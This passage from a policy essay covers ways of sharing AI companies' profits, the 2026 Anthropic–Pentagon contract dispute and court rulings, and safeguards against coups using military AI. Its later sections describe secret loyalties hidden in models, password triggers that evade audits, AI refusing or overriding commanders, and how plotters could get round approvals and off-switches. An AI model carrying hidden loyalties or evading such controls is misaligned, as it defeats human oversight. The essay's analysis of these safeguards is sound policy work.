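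A tax on computing power would reach that company, because data centres are hard to hide, but it would also encourage companies to build them abroad. Economists disagree about whether the profits will go to the owners of hardware. Growiec and colleagues expect AI software to become so abundant that nearly all income goes to the owners of physical capital such as chips and robots, which would make a token tax irrelevant in the long run. In Wossnig's model, the lasting profit goes to whoever owns the AI models and licenses them, and taxes on computing largely miss it. Which owners profit depends on how much competition AI companies will face. A country that hosts both kinds of owner could tax all capital income without having to predict which kind will profit.

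*Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) finds that a government should start taxing AI when office workers begin to consider switching to manual jobs. That could happen by 2030 in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, where pay falls for office work and rises for manual work.

### Owning part of the companies

Governments could also take shares in AI companies, hold them in a public fund, and use the returns to benefit citizens. Alaska and Norway built similar funds with oil money. Alaska saves at least a quarter of its mineral royalties. Its fund holds over $89 billion, or about $120,000 per resident, and paid each resident $1,000 in 2025, according to *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a summary of a Senate bill. Norway taxes oil profits at 78%. Its fund holds $2.2 trillion, or about $390,000 per Norwegian, and contributes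 more to the national budget than oil does, according to Hill and Menke in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*.

Norway can tax oil profits at 78% because oil companies can't move the oil fields. An AI company could copy its models to another country in an afternoon, although its staff and data centres would take longer to move. An AI company might also have more influence over the government than an oil company has. If one company's AI ran the tax office and part of the army, ministers would hesitate to double its taxes.

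The Senate bill, which Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026, would impose a one-time 50% tax, paid in newly issued shares, on AI companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales. A company that moved abroad would still owe the tax if its managers stayed in the United States or most of its shareholders remained the same. Sam Altman has proposed instead that six large companies each give the government a 5% stake. Hill and Menke value the combined stakes at about $800 billion.

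Suppose each fund paid out 5% of its value a year, as the Sanders bill requires. Altman's fund would pay $40 billion. The fund under the bill would be worth $7 trillion, according to Sen. Bernie Sanders's office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, so it would pay $350 billion. The yearly amount per person depends heavily on who hosts the companies and who shares the money:

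| Who receives the payments | 5% stakes in six companies | 50% stakes under the Sanders bill |
|---|---|---|
| Americans (343 million) | $117 | $1,020 |
| Norwegians, if Norway hosted the companies (5.6 million) | $7,100 | $62,500 |
| Everyone in the world (8.3 billion) | $5 | $42 |

A 5% stake in OpenAI alone would pay each American about $9 a year at the company's November valuation of $1.25 trillion (Nairametrics, *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation*, 2026). Even the $1,020 a year from the Sanders fund is less than a week's pay for a typical full-time American worker. To pay every American $12,000 a year, the fund would need about $82 trillion, so AI companies would have to become almost 12 times as valuable.

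The large AI companies pay small dividends or none, so a fund would probably have to sell shares to make these payments. If it sold 5% of its holding each year, it would lose half its votes in about 14 years.

American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* argues that government directors would put politics ahead of customers, and that putting them on the boards of rival companies could lead those companies to coordinate. Investors would also pay less for a start-up that would lose half its equity if it succeeded, and a start-up with $199 million in sales would have a strong reason to stop growing.

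Public ownership might also make the government too friendly to the companies. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) points out that a government that owns shares profits when the companies grow. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that companies may be offering stakes partly to protect themselves from regulation.

The Sanders bill has little chance for now. BillTrack50 (2026) lists no action since the Senate sent it to the Finance Committee on 18 June, and the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) notes that companies could challenge it as unconstitutional. President Trump prefers voluntary stakes but had released no details by July.

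Anthropic has set up a private alternative, described in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). The company commits 5% of its shares to a fund for public purposes, subject to shareholders' approval. The board may add 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a baseline. But Anthropic owns the fund outright, so the public has no say in how it spends the money.

### Countries that only buy AI

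A country without AI companies of its own could lose wages and tax revenue to automation and have no shares to take in return. Wossnig models a country like Britain, where foreign owners collect licence fees worth about an eighth of output and gradually acquire about 70% of the country's capital. A wealth tax on residents can't reach those owners, but the country can tax AI companies' sales there or the licence fees as they leave. If British customers spent $50 billion a year on American AI, a 3% levy would raise $1.5 billion, or about $22 per person.

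Such a levy may not survive pressure from the companies' home government. Canada cancelled its digital services tax in June 2025, the day before the first payments were due, because Trump had broken off trade talks over it.

Countries can also buy shares on the stock market, as Norway's fund does. The news site Lowyat.NET reports in *PM* that Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, has told two ministries to study an AI wealth fund, but he hasn't said how Malaysia would pay for it. A country needs savings to buy shares at full price, so this option is least useful to the poorest countries.

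### Promising to share a windfall

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) suggests that AI companies promise to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold, such as 1% of world output. That is now about $1.2 trillion a year, far more than any company has ever made in profit. A company that made a profit of $3 trillion and gave away 20% of the excess would donate $360 billion, or $43 for every person in the world. The promise costs a company almost nothing today because it will probably never have to pay, and unlike a national tax, the promise could help people everywhere.

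But AI companies could transform the economy without their profits reaching the threshold of a windfall clause. In the future Goldstein and Salib describe, competition holds even the largest AI companies to about $100 billion in profit each, so the clause would pay nothing.

Companies may also abandon the promise when it starts to look expensive. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything beyond that going to its nonprofit parent. It dropped the cap in its 2025 restructuring and gave the nonprofit about 26% of the shares instead. The nonprofit may well be better off with the shares unless OpenAI becomes enormously profitable, which is the situation the cap was designed for.

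### Basic income

A universal basic income is a regular payment to everyone, with no conditions. At $12,000 a year it would cost the United States about $4.1 trillion, more than half of what the federal government now spends. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei suggests paying for it with taxes on AI companies or higher taxes on capital gains.

The usual objection is that people would work less. In a large American trial that Altman helped to fund, people who received $1,000 a month for three years worked a little over an hour less per week than those who received $50. A reduction in work would matter less in an automated economy, which would need less of it from humans. A larger problem is that a fixed payment shrinks relative to the economy as the economy grows. A payment of $12,000 a year is about 13% of American output per person today, but would be about 5% after ten years of 10%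 growth. Growiec and colleagues suggest linking the payment to income from capital, though they expect owners to lobby for slower increases.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* ties its recommendations to the unemployment rate. At 5% unemployment, it recommends training grants, wage insurance and broader investment accounts. At 10%, it recommends more generous unemployment benefits. It recommends basic income and public wealth funds only if unemployment becomes unprecedented. Waiting avoids spending heavily on a problem that may never arrive. But by the time unemployment is that high, workers would have lost much of the leverage they could have used to demand a basic income, so it may be safer to pass the law early and have the payments start automatically if unemployment reaches that level.

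OpenAI has also called for a public wealth fund and for taxes "related to automated labor", as Fortune (2026) reports. OpenAI's paper doesn't specify how to finance the fund, according to The Decoder.

### Competition and access

Antitrust law could stop one AI supplier from overcharging every other business. Regulators can break up a company, forbid it to favour its own products or make it license its technology. In 1956 the American telephone monopoly, Bell, had to license its existing patents for free. Watzinger and colleagues, in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020), found that this lastingly increased innovation in other industries but not in telecommunications, where Bell could still shut out competitors. This suggests that access to a leading AI model would not help rivals much if the model's owner also controlled the chips or customers they needed.

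Courts have been cautious about break-ups. In September 2025 an American judge ordered Google to share some search data with competitors and banned exclusive deals for its search engine and Gemini app, but refused to make it sell its Chrome browser. The Sanders bill would go much further and give large companies 90 days to separate their AI businesses from everything else, whereas Bell's break-up in the 1980s took two years.

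More competition would lower prices, but it would not give people without savings a share of the profits. It would also increase the pressure to replace people, and forced licensing could spread dangerous abilities such as hacking.

Governments could also give everyone access to capable AI. An allowance of $20 a month for each American would cost about $82 billion a year. But when Bottleneck Labs set agents to make money, each used about $400 of computing in three days. At that rate, $20 would run an agent for less than four hours, which is enough to help someone appeal against a benefits decision but not to compete with an automated company.

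### Sharing power as well as income

Alaska's dividend shows how easily a government can reduce a payment. In 2016 the governor cut it by about half, to $1,022, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that he was allowed to. Alaskans then elected a governor who had promised to restore the full amount, but the state has usually paid less than the old formula would require. Alaskans couldn't protect the dividend even with votes, courts and jobs, and people without jobs would be in a weaker position.

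Giving people their own shares would be safer, because to take the gains away a government would have to confiscate property, not just change a budget. Growiec and colleagues warn that people must not be able to sell these shares, or ownership would become concentrated again. This happened in Russia after 1992, when many citizens quickly sold the vouchers they had received for shares in state companies. Even if people kept their shares, small shareholders have little say in a company, especially one whose founders hold most of the votes.

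Two American deals from 2025 show that a government can acquire income and control separately. The US government took a stake of about 10% in the chip-maker Intel but no board seat, and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. In US Steel, it took a single "golden share", which pays nothing but lets the president veto decisions such as closing certain plants.

The Sanders bill combines the two. A seven-member commission would vote the public's shares and choose directors, who could put worker welfare or public safety ahead of profit. The president would nominate the commissioners from a list provided by Congress, and no more than four could belong to one party. A president who still gained control of the commission would have half the votes at every leading AI company, which would greatly help someone planning the kind of coup that Forethought describes. Splitting the votes among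 several bodies, such as states, unions and randomly chosen citizens, would reduce this risk but slow decisions.

Employees could also have seats on the board. German companies with more than 2,000 employees must give workers half the seats on the supervisory board, although the chair, whom shareholders can choose, breaks ties. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) found that companies required to give workers a third of the seats invested more, although critics have long argued that such rules scare off investment. There was no clear effect on profits, and wages did not rise. The companies also used more capital per worker, so the seats evidently didn't prevent automation. Because the German rules depend on the number of employees, a company that went from 2,500 workers to 400 by automating would usually no longer have to give them any seats. A rule for automated companies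 would have to be based on sales instead, or give seats to the public.

A more direct approach is to keep people in certain jobs. Amodei favours tax incentives for companies that avoid layoffs, but accepts that these would be inefficient. Such incentives would preserve incomes, but a job gives its holder power only if the company can't act when that person refuses. A law could, for example, require human approval for large payments or for changes to the AI managers' instructions. These people would need time to check what they approve, and protection from dismissal. European law already protects companies' data protection officers from dismissal for doing their job.

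The main objection is that companies subject to such rules would lose business to companies that are exempt. Suppose an automated company has $1 billion in sales and $10 million in profit, and the law makes it employ 100 people at $150,000 each. That costs $15 million, and if its competitors were exempt, the company couldn't raise prices to cover it and would make a loss. If the rule covered every company that sold in the country, including foreign ones, they could all raise prices by 1.5% and none would lose business to the others. The country's exporters would still be at a disadvantage abroad unless other governments adopted the same rule.

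## Who should decide what an automated force will refuse to do?

Elected lawmakers should probably decide, by passing a short list of orders that military machines must refuse. Courts could interpret the list, and testers outside the chain of command could check that the machines follow it. So far, the United States has mostly left the matter to contracts between the Pentagon and AI companies, and in 2026 a dispute over one of those contracts went to court.

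### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms let the Pentagon use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but they had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. At first the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security risk. It gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 an agreement worth up to $200 million, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

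That autumn the Pentagon asked to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that lawmakers had not foreseen how AI could be used for surveillance. American agencies can already buy people's location data from commercial brokers, and AI could combine such records into detailed histories of millions of people's lives.

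On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. If he refused, Hegseth would either ban Claude as dangerous by declaring Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to requisition it as essential, without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. The Pentagon had up to six months to phase Claude out. The war with Iran began on 28 February, with Claude reportedly still in use.

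### Why two courts disagreed

In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. Anthropic had to challenge the designations in separate courts, and it won one case and lost the other.

| | Judge Lin, California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the US Code's title on the armed forces | Section 4713, from a 2018 law on supply-chain security |
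| Who can be a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

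Lin accepted that the Pentagon may buy AI from whomever it likes. But she found that the government had gone much further than changing suppliers and had retaliated against protected speech. Its whole justification was a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was being hostile in the press. Two days after the date on the memo, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, Lin also thought the Pentagon had misunderstood how the technology works, and that Anthropic could easily have corrected the misunderstanding if given the chance.

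Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held for the D.C. Circuit that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude whenever it trains the model to refuse a task, whatever the company's reasons, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. Katsas did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions. He described two dangers: a restricted model might shut down during an operation, and an unrestricted one might invent targets. But he concluded that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance them, in a passage RedState quotes in full.

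The two rulings can both be right about what the statutes mean, because the statutes are worded differently. They are harder to reconcile on free speech. Lin thought Anthropic's criticism was a substantial reason for the ban. Katsas pointed out that the Pentagon had put up with such criticism for years and kept negotiating, and acted only when Anthropic refused the clause.

The judges also emphasised different facts about what Anthropic could do. Lin found it undisputed that the company cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it. Anthropic therefore had no technical means of enforcing the limits in the contract. Katsas worried that it could enforce them through training, so that a defence system might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. They can both be right, since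 a company that can't reach a deployed model can still train its next one to refuse. The Pentagon tests each new model before using it, which should reveal common refusals but could miss one that occurs only in an unusual battle.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant to stop hostile or deceptive interference, and warned that contractors would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated themselves. Under the majority's reading, according to National Law Review, a supplier might count as a risk if it can push software updates or cut off a customer who doesn't pay.

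On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by early December. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but because of Lin's ruling, it can't stop those contractors from using Claude for other customers.

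### What the other suppliers accepted

In his strategy memo of 9 January, Hegseth had already required an "any lawful use" clause in all Pentagon contracts for AI services. OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the ban on Anthropic, and xAI and Google reportedly also accepted lawful-use terms.

OpenAI published part of its contract with the Pentagon. The Pentagon may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. On its face, this limit would weaken if the Pentagon relaxed its policy, whereas Anthropic's would have stayed in place until Anthropic agreed to change it. OpenAI says its contract prevents this by holding the Pentagon to the rules in force at signing.

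OpenAI also said it would run the models on its own cloud service, behind safety software that it controls. In a leaked message to staff, Amodei called this software "safety theater". But if it works as OpenAI describes, it could restrict the Pentagon more in practice than Anthropic's clauses did, because OpenAI could block a forbidden request, while Anthropic could only object to one it found out about.

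### Should a company have a say?

The best argument for the Pentagon's position is that voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. A supplier that could withhold its software during a war would have unelected influence over foreign policy. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of their limits. If so, an officer facing incoming missiles might have had to wait for the company's approval. Amodei's public position was that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

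The best argument for a supplier's limits is that other checks may be disappearing. Soldiers can refuse an unlawful order, but an automated force has few soldiers. Judges often defer to the president on military matters, as the D.C. Circuit did in Anthropic's case, and Congress usually acts slowly. The supplier may be the only party outside the chain of command that knows what the machines will do and can refuse. Retired senior officers, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google all filed briefs on Anthropic's side.

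But a supplier is a weak check if the government can buy from someone else. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors, and he was right. A supplier that can veto an army's actions in real time could also be dangerous, because its leaders might have built a secret loyalty into the machines.

A condition of sale is different from a veto over operations, though, because a customer who knows before signing that a model may not control lethal weapons can plan around this or go elsewhere. I think Anthropic was entitled to set that condition and the Pentagon to reject it. The attempt to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor is much harder to defend. If a company can lose its other customers for refusing a contract term, suppliers will also be afraid to refuse a president who wants machines that obey only him. Anthropic survived, and its valuation rose, but it says the designation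 cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A smaller company might have gone bankrupt or given in.

### AI that follows the law

Governments could avoid relying on presidents or companies by building machines that obey the law. Soldiers already have a similar duty. American service members must obey lawful orders, and may presume that an order is lawful unless it is plainly illegal, such as an order to murder prisoners.

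Human soldiers can respond differently to the same order. In October 1956 an Israeli border police commander ordered his men to shoot villagers who broke a curfew, including those who had not heard about it. In Kafr Qasim they killed nearly 50 people, most of them coming home from work. Officers in neighbouring villages received the same order and held their fire. An Israeli court later convicted several of the men who had obeyed, ruling that soldiers must refuse an obviously illegal order. A force that ran on one AI model would probably have behaved the same way in every village, so the people who trained the model would have decided the outcome everywhere.

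*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes designing AI agents to refuse illegal orders, even from their principals (the people or organisations they act for). It contrasts these agents with "AI henchmen", which would break the law for their principals whenever it was useful. Fear of prison can deter a human henchman, but an AI might have no reason to obey the law unless its makers gave it one. O'Keefe and colleagues would have the law place duties directly on AI agents, without making them legal persons or giving them rights. They think refusing illegal orders matters especially when AI does government work, because a state with obedient henchmen could easily abuse its power.

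The law is often unclear, however. The rule of proportionality, for instance, does not state how many civilian deaths would be excessive. An AI that refused every order it had doubts about would be useless in a war. Suppose a force receives 10,000 orders, one of which is unlawful, and its AI has a 99% chance of judging any given order correctly, whether lawful or unlawful. It would very probably refuse the unlawful order, but also about 100 lawful ones. Commanders would soon demand an override, which a plotter could also use.

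It would be better to have the AI refuse only blatant crimes, such as firing on unarmed protesters or arresting members of parliament on their way to a vote. Commanders could probably tolerate it wrongly refusing one lawful order in 100,000. They would still have to judge the harder cases themselves and take responsibility for their decisions.

A plotter could also lie to the AI. A human soldier outside a parliament can see who is inside, but a machine may have only the information its sensors and commanders supply. If a general falsely reports that terrorists have seized the building, storming it might seem lawful. One remedy is to require confirmation from the parliament's own officers, over a channel the general doesn't control. An enemy could exploit the same weakness to make the AI refuse a lawful strike, for example by faking video of children at a missile site.

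The hardest problem is that leaders help to write and interpret the law. In 2002 lawyers at the US Justice Department wrote opinions approving interrogation methods that included waterboarding, and the department later withdrew them. An AI that treated the executive's legal opinions as binding would have accepted those methods, so it would have to give courts priority over the government's own lawyers. Even this would fail if the legislature let the executive make laws by itself, as Germany's did for Hitler's cabinet in March 1933. An AI that followed only the statutes would then have served the dictatorship. Some refusals, such as the refusal to fire on unarmed civilians, would therefore have to stay in place whatever a new law permitted.

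An AI that refuses an order should do nothing beyond refusing. If it could also arrest its commander or take over the operation, one mistaken judgement about the law could lead it to carry out a coup.

### Dividing control among people

Forethought recommends that no single person direct enough military AI to stage a coup. A government could divide the machines among many commanders or require several people to approve any large order.

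Davidson thinks a tenth of the machines could be enough for a coup. If so, control would have to be split equally among more than ten commanders to keep each one below that share. With only five, each would have twice as many machines as a coup required, so all of them would need standing orders to stop any colleague who moved against the government. Those orders would be risky in a war, because an enemy could fake a mutiny and make the army fight itself.

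Requiring several approvals is more promising. Suppose each official has a 20% chance of joining a plot. If three officials have to approve instead of one, and they decide independently, the chance that the plot goes ahead falls from 20% to 0.8% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But the extra approvals also slow down lawful orders. If each official has a 95% chance of being reached and approving a lawful order quickly enough, all three will do so only about 86% of the time.

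| Approvals required | Plot goes ahead | Lawful order goes out in time | Plot goes ahead if there is a 10% chance that all the officials are loyalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 20% | 95% | 28% |
| 2 of 3 | 10.4% | 99.3% | 19.4% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.8% | 85.7% | 10.7% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 97.7% | 10.6% |

Requiring approval from four out of five officials stops slightly more plots than requiring it from three out of three. It also holds up far fewer lawful orders, because an order can still go ahead when one official is missing.

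The last column assumes a 10% chance that the leader has filled every post with people who will approve anything. The risk with four approvals out of five then rises from 0.7% to 10.6%, and adding more officials would barely reduce it. The officials' independence therefore matters more than their number. For example, the president, the legislature and the courts could each choose some of them, for fixed terms that end in different years. None of the three branches should be able to dismiss the others' choices.

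Approvals suit large, planned operations, where an extra half hour rarely matters, but missile defence may have only seconds to respond. It could be exempt, because a battery that can only shoot down missiles would be little use in a coup.

If four of the five approvers must agree, losing two would block every large order, so an enemy would have a strong reason to kill approvers or jam their communications. Each approver would therefore need a deputy in another place. But plotters could falsely declare an approver dead to get a friendlier deputy, so the machines should accept a deputy only after someone outside the executive has confirmed that the approver is dead or unreachable.

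### Suppliers and audits

Forethought also wants governments to buy military AI from several independent companies. If three suppliers each provided a third of the machines, a secret loyalty planted at one company would reach only a third of them. This protection would be much weaker if the companies trained their models on one another's outputs, because hidden behaviour might spread that way.

Having several suppliers would offer little protection against a head of state who could put the same clause in every contract. The Pentagon also has fewer suppliers to compare because of how it has treated Anthropic.

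In war, machines from different makers may be slower to share data, and each company's network gives enemy hackers another way in. But a flaw that disabled one company's machines would leave the rest working. Armed forces already accept some of these drawbacks with aircraft and missiles, and doing so seems worthwhile here too.

Auditors could look for secret loyalties before deployment, but testing a model's behaviour is not enough to find them. If a loyalty appears in one situation in a million, an auditor who tries 100,000 random situations has only about a 10% chance of seeing it. If it depends on a password that the plotter chose, random testing will almost certainly miss it. Forethought therefore wants auditors to examine the training data and the code as well as the finished model.

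According to Judge Lin's order, deployed Claude models don't change by themselves, which gives auditors something fixed to examine. But armies at war want to update their software quickly. A sensible compromise would be to audit the central model thoroughly and let units change parts such as navigation and jamming resistance after a much shorter check. Auditors would also learn the system's weaknesses, so an enemy would try to recruit them. Splitting the work among several teams would limit what one spy could steal.

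### Off-switches and a ban on use at home

A hard-coded off-switch would let someone stop the machines even if their commander wanted them to continue. It would be a check on the president only if someone else held it, such as the legislature or a court. Whoever held it could be threatened, and an enemy who stole the code that activates it could disarm the country in a moment. Giving each unit its own code would reduce the damage from a theft, but stopping the whole force would take longer.

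The machines could instead need regular permission from the legislature to keep working, renewed every 90 days, for example. Jamming would be less of a problem, because each machine would need to receive a message only once in that time. But a coup can be over in days, so the plotters could have almost three months to force the legislature to renew. Renewal would be more useful against a president who gradually ignored the courts, since the legislature could let the permission lapse without organising any resistance.

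Lawmakers could also forbid automated forces from acting against citizens at home. The United States already restricts the use of federal troops as police under the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878, though the president can get around this by invoking the Insurrection Act. A ban built into the machines would be harder to get around. It would barely hinder them in a war abroad, but it would block the use that someone plotting to seize power needs most.

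However, a complete ban would be disastrous for a country under invasion, such as Ukraine, which fights almost entirely on its own territory. The ban would need an exception for defence, and a plotter would claim that the exception applied. The legislature could reduce this risk by approving a map of combat zones, outside which armed machines could shoot down missiles and drones but not attack people. An enemy might then fake satellite navigation signals so that the machines' navigation systems wrongly placed them outside the zone, so the machines would need other ways to find their position.

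### Could a leader remove the safeguards?

Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to seizing power. It still thinks they would help, because removing some of them takes more than one person, and because a leader may never consider a coup unless an easy opportunity appears. It also argues that even powerful people should want these safeguards, since none of them can be sure of ending up in charge.

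This is a good reason to put the most important safeguards in place before machines replace many soldiers, while a leader who wanted to remove the safeguards would still need people's cooperation. It is also a reason to write them into statute. Hegseth escaped Anthropic's two limits within months by changing suppliers. An act of Congress with the same limits would have applied to every supplier, and he would have needed Congress to change it.

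## What limits on autonomous weapons have governments set?

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The law of war applies to them as it does to any weapon, and some governments have set rules for their own forces, which they can change. On 21 November 2026, after more than a decade of talks, states agreed to develop international rules within two years, but did not decide whether the rules would be binding. A binding treaty would be hard to enforce, because a software update can make a remotely controlled drone autonomous.

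### The American directive

The best-known national rules are in Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy that dates from 2012. The updated version, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. A commander could order a drone to destroy any tank it found in a certain valley during the next hour, without seeing the tanks first. If the drone could not stay within the time and area the commander intended, it would have to break off or ask for instructions.

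Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the directive for leaving "appropriate levels" undefined. American diplomats have argued, reasonably, that no single level suits every weapon. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles needs different rules from a drone that hunts for vehicles in a town. But without a definition, outsiders would struggle to show that a weapon breaks the policy.

The Pentagon's policy chief, its research chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development. The policy chief and vice chairman must approve it again before it enters service, as must the head of acquisition. A modified weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, targets or intended surroundings differ substantially from those the officials reviewed.

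Many weapons don't need this review. Supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming missiles are exempt, as are weapons that attack only targets a person has selected. The directive doesn't apply to mines or cyber weapons. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review for "urgent military need", according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Congress now requires the Pentagon to report each waiver within 30 days, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws. In 2023 Breaking Defense reported a Pentagon statement implying that no weapon had yet gone through the senior review, though later statements were more ambiguous.

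The Trump administration wants looser rules. Under Secretary Emil Michael told a Senate hearing in May 2026 that the directive "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. One of his examples was a planned space-based interceptor that would have to hit a missile within 90 seconds of launch. On 5 June, President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive (Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*). The memorandum also reversed several Biden-era oversight requirements (DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026). In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that a hasty rewrite could endanger American troops and allies,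 and asked what the Pentagon would do if it shortened testing or reduced human judgement.

The Pentagon had already changed its guidance on choosing targets. In a new chapter, approved in April, it anticipates systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. That would move people from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. That may be true now, but it does not rule out the change.

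The US Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for fiscal 2027 would put some limits on autonomous weapons into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would require operators to be able to supervise and stop the weapons, and require records of how the weapons select targets. It would also create a register of failures and near misses, and forbid using AI to decide on a nuclear launch, though not to choose nuclear targets. The bill also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. If Congress passed these provisions, a defence secretary could no longer drop them by rewriting a directive. But the Pentagon has asked to cut the budget of the office that would test the weapons by two thirds, which might leave that office too small for the job.

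### What other governments want

Russia told a UN meeting in September 2026 that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions on autonomous weapons. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the Russian delegate agreed that humans should control these weapons but wanted each state to choose how. In 2023 a Russian diplomat said that human control was a priority for many delegations but that Russia's priorities were "somewhat different".

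China has at times supported a ban, but only on a very narrow category of autonomous weapons. In a 2022 paper, it described unacceptable weapons as those that, among other things, operate without any human involvement and can't be stopped once they start. Few armed forces would want such a weapon, so China could support this ban and still build nearly everything it plans to.

| Government | New international rules | Human control |
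|---|---|---|
| United States | Prefers nonbinding guidelines | "Appropriate levels of human judgment", which vary by weapon |
| Russia | Opposes new restrictions | Accepts the principle, but each state should choose the method |
| China | Supports rules that every state accepts | Has suggested banning only weapons that nobody can control or stop |
| United Kingdom | Has argued that existing law is sufficient, but supports further UN work | Supports control suited to the context |
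| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Proposed negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing without human control | Some want the stronger word "meaningful" |

The large military powers have also avoided non-binding promises. In February 2026, China, Israel, Russia and the United States declined to sign a voluntary declaration at an international summit on military AI (Hiebert, *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*). Only 35 of the 85 countries there signed.

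### From the first talks to November 2026

Diplomats first discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva in 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This treaty restricts weapons such as blinding lasers and incendiary bombs. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so one objection can block a proposal. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025), India, Israel, Russia and the United States have repeatedly used this rule to prevent negotiations on a binding treaty.

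In 2019 the members of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons endorsed 11 general principles, including that responsibility cannot pass from people to machines. In 2023 they gave a group of government experts three years to draft the elements of an agreement, without deciding whether it would be binding. The group met formally for only 30 days in that time and adopted a nonbinding text on 5 September 2026.

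States that wanted a treaty made major concessions to reach this consensus. The United States and Russia were among the states that insisted on late changes, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The final text no longer mentioned the design and development of weapons, ethics, or whether a weapon is predictable, reliable and explainable. But 76 states now supported starting treaty negotiations. Seventy of them belonged to the convention, a majority that would have been enough under ordinary voting rules.

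The members met again from 16 November to decide what to do with the text. Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda, and the United States proposed five years of discussion on voluntary guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). Delegates reached a compromise at about 4:30 a.m. on 21 November. Some had objected to the word "negotiate", so the experts' mandate is to "develop" an agreement, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts have two years, and will also recommend whether the agreement should be legally binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026).

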